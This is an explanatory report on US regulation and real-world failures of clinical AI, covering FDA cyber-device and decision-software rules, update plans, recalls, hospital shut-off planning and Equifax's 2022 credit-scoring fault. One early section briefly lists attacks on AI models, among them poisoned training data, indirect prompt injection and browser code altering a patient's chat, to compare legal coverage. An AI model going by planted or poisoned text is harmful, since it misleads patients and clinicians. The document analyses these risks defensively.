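Section 524B of the U.S. Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, applies to manufacturers seeking permission to sell a "cyber device", broadly a medical device with software that can connect to the internet. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, manufacturers must give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. They must also plan how they will find and fix weaknesses after sale, issue patches, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

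In February 2026, the FDA revised its compliance guidance to align it with new quality management rules, making changes that DLA Piper (2026) describes as minor. According to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, the guidance recommends an assessment of weaknesses in each component and threat modelling, in which the manufacturer works out how an attacker could reach the device and what would follow. These recommendations are not binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026), unlike the duties in the statute.

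These tools work better for ordinary software than for language models. A component list may name the model inside a product, but it doesn't list the documents used to train it. Patching vulnerabilities in the surrounding software doesn't remove the effects of poisoned training data, which last until someone retrains or replaces the model. Section 524B also doesn't cover chatbots that the FDA does not regulate as devices.

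### The HIPAA Security Rule and NIST's classification

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to health care providers, insurers, claims processors and contractors that handle patient data for them. They must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information, which includes analysing risks, controlling access and keeping backups. Some safeguards, including encryption, are "addressable", meaning an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why the standard measure is unsuitable.

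In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule in response to a rise in large breaches between 2018 and 2023 (Bourque, 2026, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*). The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards and require a full inventory of technology, according to the law firm Clark Hill. It would also explicitly require multi-factor authentication, the control missing from Change Healthcare's portal. The existing rule still applies for now. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that HHS has moved the proposal from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and delayed the final rule's projected date from May 2026 to July 2027.

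| Attack | Section 524B and FDA guidance | HIPAA Security Rule |
|---|---|---|
| False articles on the web enter training data | Threat modelling can include it, but component lists don't reveal it | Not covered, because nobody touches patient data |
| An insider alters a hospital's training images | Covered only if the manufacturer's threat model extends to its data suppliers | Covered if the images are identifiable patient data |
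| Code in a patient's browser alters a chat | Covered only if the chatbot is a device | Mostly missed, because the patient's computer is outside the rule |
| Someone alters a scan or video on its way to a model | Covered if the model is part of a device | Covered as a breach of integrity |
| A misleading note arrives in a record or library | Threat modelling can include it | Covers unauthorised edits to a record, but not a false public guideline |
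| Ransomware stops a hospital or claims processor | Covers devices, not the organisation's other systems | Covered, including backups and recovery |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning that imposes no duties. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can access. For generative AI, NIST classifies the poisoning of training data as a supply-chain attack. It also separates direct attacks, in which the user manipulates the model, from indirect injection through material that the model reads. The browser attack on medical chat fits neither category neatly, because the planted text arrives in the user's message but the user is the victim. A manufacturer that uses the classification as a checklist for its threat model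 is less likely to overlook poisoning, which the statute doesn't mention.

The developer of a general-purpose model trained on web text is best placed to prevent poisoning, but it has no duty to do so under US medical device or patient privacy law if it sells no medical devices and handles no patient data. A hospital or device maker that builds on the model takes on the risk, usually without being able to inspect the training data. EU law adds cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, but an American hospital would have to ask for equivalent protection in its contract.

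## How the US Food and Drug Administration regulates clinical decision software

The cybersecurity duties of device makers apply only to software that is legally a medical device, and so do the FDA's requirements for evidence, updates and incident reports. In December 2016, Congress took some decision software out of that category with the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document reissued on 29 January, sets out the agency's reading of the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

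1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
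4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy. The developer normally decides whether its product meets them, although it can ask the FDA for its view. Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails the third criterion, which covers only advice to healthcare professionals. The government can bring exempt software back under device rules if it finds, after a comment period, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

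### An image reader, a sepsis alert and a language model

| Criterion | Image reader | Sepsis alert | Language model that suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Fails | Passes with occasional test results, fails with frequent monitoring data | Passes if it reads only notes and ordinary test results |
| 2. Medical information | Fails | Same as for criterion 1 | Passes if its sources are well accepted |
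| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Fails | Passes with a list, fails with a single diagnosis |
| 4. Independent review | Makes no difference | Fails | Depends on the explanation and the urgency |
| Outcome | Device | Device | Depends on the design |

Software that marks abnormalities on a scan and rates their severity fails the first three criteria for exemption. If it gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead, it would pass the third but would still be a device, because it analyses an image. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can be exempt. In one of the FDA's examples, the software takes a report of low bone density and small fractures in the neck and lists options for follow-up.

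In another example, the FDA says that software is a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A blood pressure reading from a routine check is medical information, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings form a pattern, which is a further reason to treat the software that uses them as a device. A deterioration alert based on such readings therefore fails all four criteria. Epic's sepsis model closely resembles the FDA's example. However, the guidance is not binding, and an alert's use in hundreds of hospitals does not mean that the FDA has cleared it.

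The language model is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose it reads a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results and suggests several diagnoses. It meets the first criterion, and its list of diagnoses meets the third. It may not meet the second if it was trained on web text, because the FDA treats a diagnostic tool as a device if nobody can verify that its information comes from "well-understood and accepted sources".

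To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that a developer describe the software's purpose, inputs, underlying method, data and validation results in plain language. The software should also show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review, but did not say whether an explanation written by the model itself would be enough. A language model can write a convincing justification for a wrong answer, so a clinician who checks only that justification could miss the error.

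The same model could also be exempt for some patients and not for others. Penda's AI Consult comments on both colds and infants who are short of oxygen. Under the US criteria, its comments on colds might be exempt, but its comments on the infants support an urgent decision and would make the software a device.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA published the new guidance on 6 January without first seeking public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The statute had not changed, so the FDA could change only how it interpreted and enforced the law.

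The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance classified such software as a device because it did not give the clinician a list of options. The law firm Covington explains that developers therefore seemed to need a list even if only one option was clinically appropriate. For example, software that recommended the one suitable antibiotic would have been a device, but adding unsuitable antibiotics to the screen could have made it exempt.

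The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software, although it still fails the third criterion and is legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* states that such software can now be considered exempt, but the text of the guidance supports Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it fails the criterion and that the FDA has kept the power to withdraw its discretion. A developer who relies on the policy therefore takes some risk that a later FDA will require clearance.

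The guidance also drops a 2022 statement that any risk score for a specific disease fails the third criterion. A single score can now receive the same discretion. The FDA illustrates the limits with paired examples, including these:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
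| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |
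| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image |

The examples do not define when a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one, and a National Law Review article notes that the guidance does not specify how the FDA will judge this. Doctors often disagree about treatment, so two developers could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same product.

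The FDA also appears to expect less technical detail from developers than it did in 2022. A summary of the general approach may be enough, and it should suit the user's level and put the most important information first. This makes sense for clinicians, who have little time to read long technical files. It also lets companies keep more of their methods private.

### Time-critical decisions and automation bias

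The FDA kept its position on urgent decisions but moved it from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that a clinician who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 6 January version still contained some of the old wording under the third criterion, and the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove it.

Gonzalez and Newberger think the move has little practical effect, since urgent software already counted as a device. But it does affect the new policy on single recommendations, under which the FDA uses its discretion to excuse only a failure of the third criterion. A sepsis alert with a single output might have qualified for that discretion if urgency counted only under the third criterion, but it doesn't because urgency now counts under the fourth.

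The FDA has not defined "time-critical". The example of a heart or circulatory event in the next 24 hours does not set a strict cut-off. At the March briefing, an official said that software is not automatically a device because it predicts harm within 24 hours, issues an alert or is used in intensive care. The test is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the advice. A developer whose product predicts deterioration over three days therefore has to judge whether clinicians would have that time, and may get it wrong.

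The FDA's reasoning rests on automation bias, which it divides into following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper. That paper is weak evidence, but newer experiments with clinicians support the FDA's concern. They also suggest that giving doctors time is not enough to prevent automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and those who received flawed advice still did worse. The FDA may therefore be right to worry about automation bias in urgent software, but may underestimate it in other software.

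### The case for looser rules and the case against

Supporters of the change can point to tools that the old interpretation delayed for little benefit. Preparing an FDA submission takes money and time, and a small developer may abandon a simple risk calculator rather than prepare one. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not written. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, and describe the 2022 disclosure requirements as "virtually impossible to meet".

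The supporters have the better argument on single recommendations. A list containing two poor options does not protect a patient, and a hurried clinician might choose one of them.

The argument against the change is that the FDA removed a check without replacing it. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A score can use ordinary inputs, come with a clear explanation and still rank patients badly. The developer is supposed to describe its validation results, but no regulator has to review them before hospitals use the product. A company's own results can differ widely from those at other hospitals, as Epic's did for its first sepsis model.

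An exempt product also falls outside the FDA's incident reporting system, so its failures are less likely to become known. The remaining safeguard is the clinician's independent review, which the experiments on automation bias suggest is unreliable.

Requiring clearance would not solve all of these problems, as the evidence on cleared devices below shows. A modest alternative would be to require developers of exempt software to publish their validation results, including results from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Software that gives a single recommendation would still be exempt from premarket review, but buyers would have results to check.

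The 2026 guidance makes a larger change for risk scores and for language models that suggest diagnoses in routine care than for software that reads medical images or issues urgent alerts. Covington's view that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift is accurate for image-reading and urgent-alert software. The FDA announced the guidance as an AI policy, but it barely mentions AI.

### Evidence for clearance

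Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate and be at least as safe and effective, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

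For software that reads medical images, the evidence for clearance typically includes a test on stored scans whose correct diagnosis is known. The manufacturer reports sensitivity and specificity, and sometimes compares doctors' readings with and without the software. Such a test can show that the software finds what it is supposed to find, but not whether doctors will act on the result or whether patients will live longer.

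Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical literature for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A test of patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

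The search may have missed trials that used a different product name, and not every device needs a trial that measures survival. Software that measures a heart chamber on an ultrasound scan, for example, can be checked against experts' measurements. But even if the search missed many trials, most devices would still lack a prospective one. The review *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an analysis in which most cleared AI devices were supported by retrospective studies at a single site, with limited information about the patients.

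Lunde identifies the reliance on predicates as one of the obstacles to rigorous testing. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial of patient outcomes if its new product needs only to match an older one that never had such a trial.

### Updating a model under a change control plan

A manufacturer traditionally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages updates to machine learning models, even when new data would improve them. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, in the same law that created the cybersecurity duties. The FDA reviews the plan with the original product, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

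FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that a manufacturer's plan for modifying an AI device describe the planned modifications, give a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device has to keep its intended use. If a modified version fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. Any change outside the plan follows the ordinary rules.

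The plan below is an invented example for software that flags a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model on X-rays from more makes of machine. The condition, the adult patients and the type of output stay the same. |
| Test | Run the authorised and retrained versions on the same 2,000 X-rays, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists have agreed that 400 show a collapsed lung. |
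| Acceptance threshold | The 95% intervals must rule out a fall of more than 2 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. Measured sensitivity must not fall by more than 3 points on any type of machine. |
| Fallback | Keep the authorised version if any test fails. After a release, restore it within 24 hours if a monthly audit finds sensitivity below 85%. |

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model and gets these results:

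| | Authorised version | Retrained version | Change in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 400 collapsed lungs | 360 (90%) | 368 (92%) | +2.0 (−0.2 to +4.2) | Pass |
| Specificity, 1,600 other X-rays | 1,440 (90%) | 1,424 (89%) | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, 100 collapsed lungs on portable machines | 88 (88%) | 83 (83%) | −5.0 | Fail |

The intervals assume that the two versions disagree on 20 of the 400 collapsed lungs and 56 of the other X-rays. The retrained version finds more collapsed lungs overall, but the manufacturer cannot release it because it does worse on X-rays from portable machines. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the overall average would have hidden worse performance on the sickest patients. A difference of five cases in 100 could be due to chance, so the rule will sometimes block a good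 update. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by testing more portable X-rays.

This plan always compares a new version with the one the FDA authorised. If each update could instead be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The plan would also need to limit how often the manufacturer can reuse the 2,000 X-rays, because someone who tries 20 retrained versions on the same images may find one that passes by luck.

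A change control plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. It does not cover dataset shift, which, as the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out, can alter a model's behaviour without any modification to the model. If a manufacturer builds its device on another company's language model, the supplier may also replace that model on its own schedule. The manufacturer would need a contract that keeps the tested version available until it has tested the next one.

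### Recalls and incident reports

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer has to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer also has to report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

Researchers reviewed 266 MAUDE reports on machine learning devices, dating from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 66% described a hazard that could have led to harm, and 4% were near misses in which someone intervened. Most of the problems were in the device, and the most common contributor was its input data. Only about 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were roughly four times as likely to involve harm. Testing the model alone would miss problems with input data and with how people use the device.

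In 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 AI devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that better testing before sale could have found some faults. Many recalls, however, are corrections, such as a software patch, that leave the product in use.

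Neither figure can be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times clinicians used these devices. The 266 reports could represent a very low rate of problems or a worrying one. Many AI devices had also been on sale for only a short time, and some are scanners in which AI is one component, so the fault may lie elsewhere. Under-reporting is probably worst for the errors that matter most here, such as an image reader missing a tumour. Staff can see when a screen freezes, but a doctor may never learn of a missed tumour, or may regard it as an ordinary diagnostic mistake.

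ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, is trying to collect some of the missing reports. In August 2026 (date from Pennic (2026), *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*), it extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports on medical technology since 1972, to cover AI errors explicitly. Clinicians and hospitals can report errors confidentially and for free, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and sends its findings to whoever submitted it. If it identifies a safety risk, it can issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

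The network accepts reports about AI tools as well as AI devices, so it can cover chatbots and note-taking software that the FDA does not regulate. It cannot require reports or order a recall. Its voluntary reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, for the same reason that the FDA's cannot.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and the 9% is a share of respondents, not of AI outputs. The 35% figure is more informative, because a hospital would expect people in these jobs to know whether they had encountered such an output.

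### Shut-offs and oversight in hospitals

Much of the work of detecting and containing failures therefore falls to hospitals. The review *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* warns buyers that market authorisation is not sufficient evidence that a product is safe and fair in their own setting or suits the way their staff work.

Some hospitals now plan how to turn off an AI tool before they deploy it, according to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders cited in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). Building the switch is usually easier than planning its use. For a sepsis alert, the hospital has to decide who may turn it off overnight, what evidence would justify doing so, and how nurses will learn that it has stopped. It also needs a fallback that staff have practised using. Otherwise, they may be reassured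 when a disabled alert doesn't sound.

Researchers have not settled which measurements should trigger action. A hospital might investigate if the number of daily alerts doubles or halves, and suspend the alert at once if a laboratory feed fails. Sensitivity is a better measure of harm, but it takes weeks to estimate, so it is more useful for scheduled reviews than for emergency stops.

Evidence from Britain suggests that hospitals often leave these arrangements until late. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes a readiness checklist that researchers applied retrospectively to two AI deployments in the National Health Service. When the tools went live or began their pilots, data protection and procurement were more complete than staff readiness, local validation, and the rules for monitoring the tools and stopping their use. Staff also lacked a clear way to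 raise disagreements between a clinician and the software. Two deployments are too few to represent the health service, and the researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would give the same scores.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises an analysis of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the analysis, which makes its methods hard to check. The title also overstates the finding, because some projects may have had oversight that the studies did not report.

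In the federal survey, by contrast, most American hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated or monitored it after launch. Both findings can be true, because a hospital's technical staff can check a model's accuracy every quarter even if the nurses who answer its alerts have no formal way to report that it is failing. Those nurses may notice a problem first, particularly if it affects one ward or group of patients and barely changes the model's average accuracy across the hospital.

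Responsibility is also unsettled when several parties could have prevented an error. In autumn 2026 the American Medical Association published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in sharing the liability, and its brief does not bind a court. The division is still reasonable, because a doctor can question a single recommendation but usually cannot retrain the model or switch it off for the whole hospital.

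## Equifax's wrong credit scores in 2022

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, companies that keep records of people's debts and payments and sell reports and scores to lenders. For about three weeks in spring 2022, it sent out wrong scores because a coding fault in its software gave the scoring models wrong numbers. The models themselves worked as designed. Input data was also the most common contributor to problems in the FDA's incident reports on machine learning devices.

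### From credit file to lending decision

A credit decision usually involves four steps:

1. The bureau keeps a file on each consumer, with accounts, payments and the dates on which lenders checked the file.
2. Software turns the file into attributes, such as the age of the oldest account.
3. A scoring model, such as one of FICO's, combines the attributes into a score.
4. The lender compares the score with its cut-offs to decide whether to lend and at what rate.

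The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, traced the fault to the software that calculates attributes. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax put test code into live use on its Online Model Server on 17 March 2022. For attributes that depend on the current date, the new code used a fixed date instead. Equifax ran scoring models on the incorrect attributes and also sold some of these attributes to other companies, whose models may have produced wrong scores too.

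The CFPB did not give the fixed date. The example below assumes that it was 1 January 2021 and that a borrower applies for a loan on 1 April 2022.

| Attribute | Correct value | Value from the fixed date | Likely effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account, opened 1 January 2018 | 4 years 3 months | 3 years | Lower |
| Time since last late payment, on 1 July 2020 | 21 months | 6 months | Lower |
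| Lenders' checks in the past month, two in March 2022 | 2 | 0 | Higher |

The borrower's file is accurate. Many people have an account age of three years, so nothing about that input to the model would mark it as an error. Testing the model on correct historical data would not have revealed the problem either. A machine learning model would have been just as vulnerable as an older scoring formula.

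### How many scores changed

Equifax (2022) said on 2 August 2022 that most scores had not changed and that fewer than 300,000 consumers had seen a shift of 25 points or more. An industry source had earlier put the share of wrong scores at about 12%, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), by Gibbs Mura, a law firm that sued Equifax, puts the total at about 4 million people over three weeks.

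| People | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 million | Any difference in a score or attribute sent to a third party | Gibbs Mura |
| More than 600,000 | Score fell by 10 points or more | CFPB |
| Fewer than 300,000 | Score shifted by 25 points or more | Equifax |
| 139,000 | Score fell by 25 points or more | CFPB |

The two figures for errors of at least 25 points are compatible if Equifax counted rises as well as falls. In that case, up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers anyone whose score or attribute differed from the correct one, in either direction, so Gibbs Mura is wrong to say that all 4 million had their scores lowered.

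The effect also varied by lender. One big bank reported that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, with an average error of 8 points, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office.

### A 25-point fall near a cut-off

Suppose a lender refuses car loans to anyone with a score below 660, and charges 10% interest for scores from 660 to 699 and 7% for scores of 700 or above. Three people each apply for a five-year loan of US$25,000, and the fault lowers each score by 25 points.

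| Correct score | Score sent | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 | 715 | Approve at 7% | Approve at 7% |
| 710 | 685 | Approve at 7%, $495 a month | Approve at 10%, $531 a month |
| 675 | 650 | Approve at 10% | Refuse |

The first borrower loses nothing. The second pays about $2,170 more over five years, and the third gets no loan. If the score is too high, the lender may approve someone it would have refused or charge too little for the risk.

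Equifax argued that only a small number of people may have received a different decision. This is plausible, because an error changes a decision only if it moves the score across a cut-off. But the CFPB concluded that thousands of consumers may have been offered worse terms. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the first person to sue, a woman in Florida, alleged that a wrong score had forced her into a car loan costing about $150 a month more.

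Mortgage applicants had some protection because mortgage lenders look at scores from all three bureaus, as The Real Deal (2022) pointed out. Suppose a lender uses the middle score, and an applicant has 705 and 720 from the other bureaus and a correct Equifax score of 712. If Equifax sends 687 instead, the middle score falls only 7 points, from 712 to 705. A car lender that buys only Equifax's score would use a score that is 25 points too low.

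### Detection, disclosure and repair

Equifax has said only that it "identified" the fault, and the CFPB's order does not describe how. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2022) asked the company in August when it had discovered the problem. It also matters who found it, because detection by Equifax's own monitoring would suggest that its controls were slow, while a report from a lender would suggest that they had failed. National Mortgage Professional's source said that Equifax credited existing controls with containing the fault, which would mean that they took about three weeks to work.

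Equifax first said it had fixed the error on 6 April. The CFPB later found that the error had lasted until 8 April, and Equifax now gives that date too, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Mortgage lenders first heard about the problem around 20 May, about six weeks after the repair, according to National Mortgage Professional. Equifax issued its public statement on 2 August, almost four months after the repair and on the same day *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story.

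National Mortgage Professional reported in May that Equifax had sent lenders corrected scores but did not plan to notify consumers. In a second statement, on 4 August, Equifax (2022) advised people who thought the fault had affected them to ask their lender, though most affected people would have had no reason to suspect it.

In its *Lender Letter (LL-2022-02)* (2022), Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, set out how to correct the wrong scores. It based its price adjustments on the corrected scores but did not require lenders to reconsider their original decisions. This sensibly avoided reopening thousands of completed loans. It did not help rejected applicants, who had no mortgage to reprice. Some lenders reportedly invited them to reapply, but Senator Warren's office noted that interest rates had risen in the meantime.

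### The duty to ensure accuracy

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when it prepares a consumer report. The duty concerns the bureau's procedures, so one wrong score does not by itself prove a violation. The CFPB found that Equifax broke this rule by not using adequate procedures when it updated its code. It also found that releasing test code was an unfair practice under a separate law.

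Equifax disputed that the accuracy duty covers credit scores, but in September 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the consumers' claim on that ground (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss*). Equifax also argued that it was not reckless because it was already replacing the old server. The judge took the replacement as a sign that the company knew the server was antiquated. These rulings were preliminary, and the parties settled before any final judgment.

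Equifax agreed in January 2025 to pay a $15 million penalty, without admitting or denying the CFPB's findings. The penalty also covered years of failures in handling consumers' disputes, so the amount for the wrong scores alone is unknown. A judge gave preliminary approval to the $100 million class settlement in August 2026, and a final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. Equifax still denies breaking the law.

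If all 4 million people claimed, each would receive less than $25, because legal fees and other costs come out of the fund first. Payments will be larger if fewer people claim. Everyone who files a valid claim gets an equal share, so a person whose score rose by two points would receive as much as someone who lost a loan.

The same Act lets consumers dispute information in their files, but this right was of little use here. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What Equifax’s credit score errors mean for consumers* (2022) explained that the wrong scores did not appear on credit reports. A borrower could therefore have checked the whole report and found nothing to dispute.

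Another Equifax coding error in March 2022 put duplicate debt-collection entries into 46,400 files. Consumers could at least see and dispute those entries. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice must include the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. A lender that relies on a bureau's score can generally use the reasons the bureau supplies with it.

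A lender using a simple scoring formula can list the attributes that took the most points off the applicant's score. A machine learning model doesn't assign each attribute a fixed number of points, because the effect of one can depend on another. One common solution, Shapley values, starts from a typical approved borrower and replaces that person's attributes with the applicant's, one at a time. It then averages each attribute's effect over every possible order of replacement.

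Suppose a model uses only two attributes, and the borrower whose score fell from 675 to 650 has the wrong values from the first table.

| Attributes entered | Score |
|---|---|
| Both from a typical approved borrower | 700 |
| Applicant's account age, typical late-payment value | 690 |
| Typical account age, applicant's late-payment value | 680 |
| Both from the applicant | 650 |

Account age lowers the score by 10 points if the software replaces it first and by 30 if second, an average of 20. The late payment lowers the score by 20 points if replaced first and by 40 if second, an average of 30. The two averages add up to the 50-point difference. The letter gives a recent late payment as the main reason and a short credit history as the second, because the late payment lowers the score more on average.

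Those reasons correctly describe how the model reached 650. The borrower cannot tell from them that the model treated a 21-month-old late payment as six months old, because the letter does not have to state the values the model used. The borrower might wonder why an old late payment counted so heavily, but both reasons are common and believable. In 2022 the lender could not have corrected the letter either, because many replies would have been due by early May, before mortgage lenders heard about the fault.

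The duty to give reasons still applies in late 2026, although the CFPB has loosened other parts of Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October over the removal or narrowing of three protections. Congress wrote the duty into the Act itself, so the CFPB cannot abolish it by changing the regulation.

A new Colorado law may do more to expose wrong inputs. From 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). State rules extend the law's definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A borrower who sees "six months since last late payment" could recognise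 the error. But if the lender's model received only a finished score from the bureau, the borrower may see 650 without learning how the bureau calculated it.

A refused applicant's rights can also depend on how the lender obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history.

### Controls that could have caught the fault

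The simplest safeguard is to check the inputs before the model runs. The software can compare the date used in each calculation with today's date and stop if they differ. It can also look for impossible values. With a fixed date of 1 January 2021, for example, an account opened in June 2021 would have a negative age. Finally, it can check that each account gets one day older every day. If thousands of accounts have the same age on Tuesday as on Monday, the calculation has gone wrong.

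Before releasing the code change, Equifax could also have scored a small random sample of files with both the old and new code, which would probably have prevented the incident. If about 12% of scores changed, a sample of 25 files would have had a 96% chance of including at least one wrong score, and a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included one. Equifax did make this comparison later in 2022, when it recalculated past scores with the corrected code to identify the people affected.

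The same comparison can run every day, using yesterday's and today's scores for a fixed set of unchanged files. Watching the average score of all applicants would work much less well. National Mortgage Professional's source gave a breakdown for mortgage scores:

- fewer than 9% changed by 10 points or less
- fewer than 3% changed by 11 to 20 points
- fewer than 1% changed by more than 20 points

If scores in these groups typically changed by 5, 15 and 30 points, the average score would have dropped by only about 1.2 points even if every change was a fall. Any rises would have made the drop smaller, and an ordinary change in the mix of applicants could have hidden it. Banks also monitor credit models by comparing predictions with defaults, but that would have taken months.

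The CFPB ordered Equifax to adopt similar controls. A review board must examine any system change that the company can reasonably expect to have a material effect on consumer files or reports. This review might miss test code released by mistake, because nobody expects test code to affect consumers. The order also requires Equifax to monitor the results of any system change, which is more useful against a repeat of this fault.

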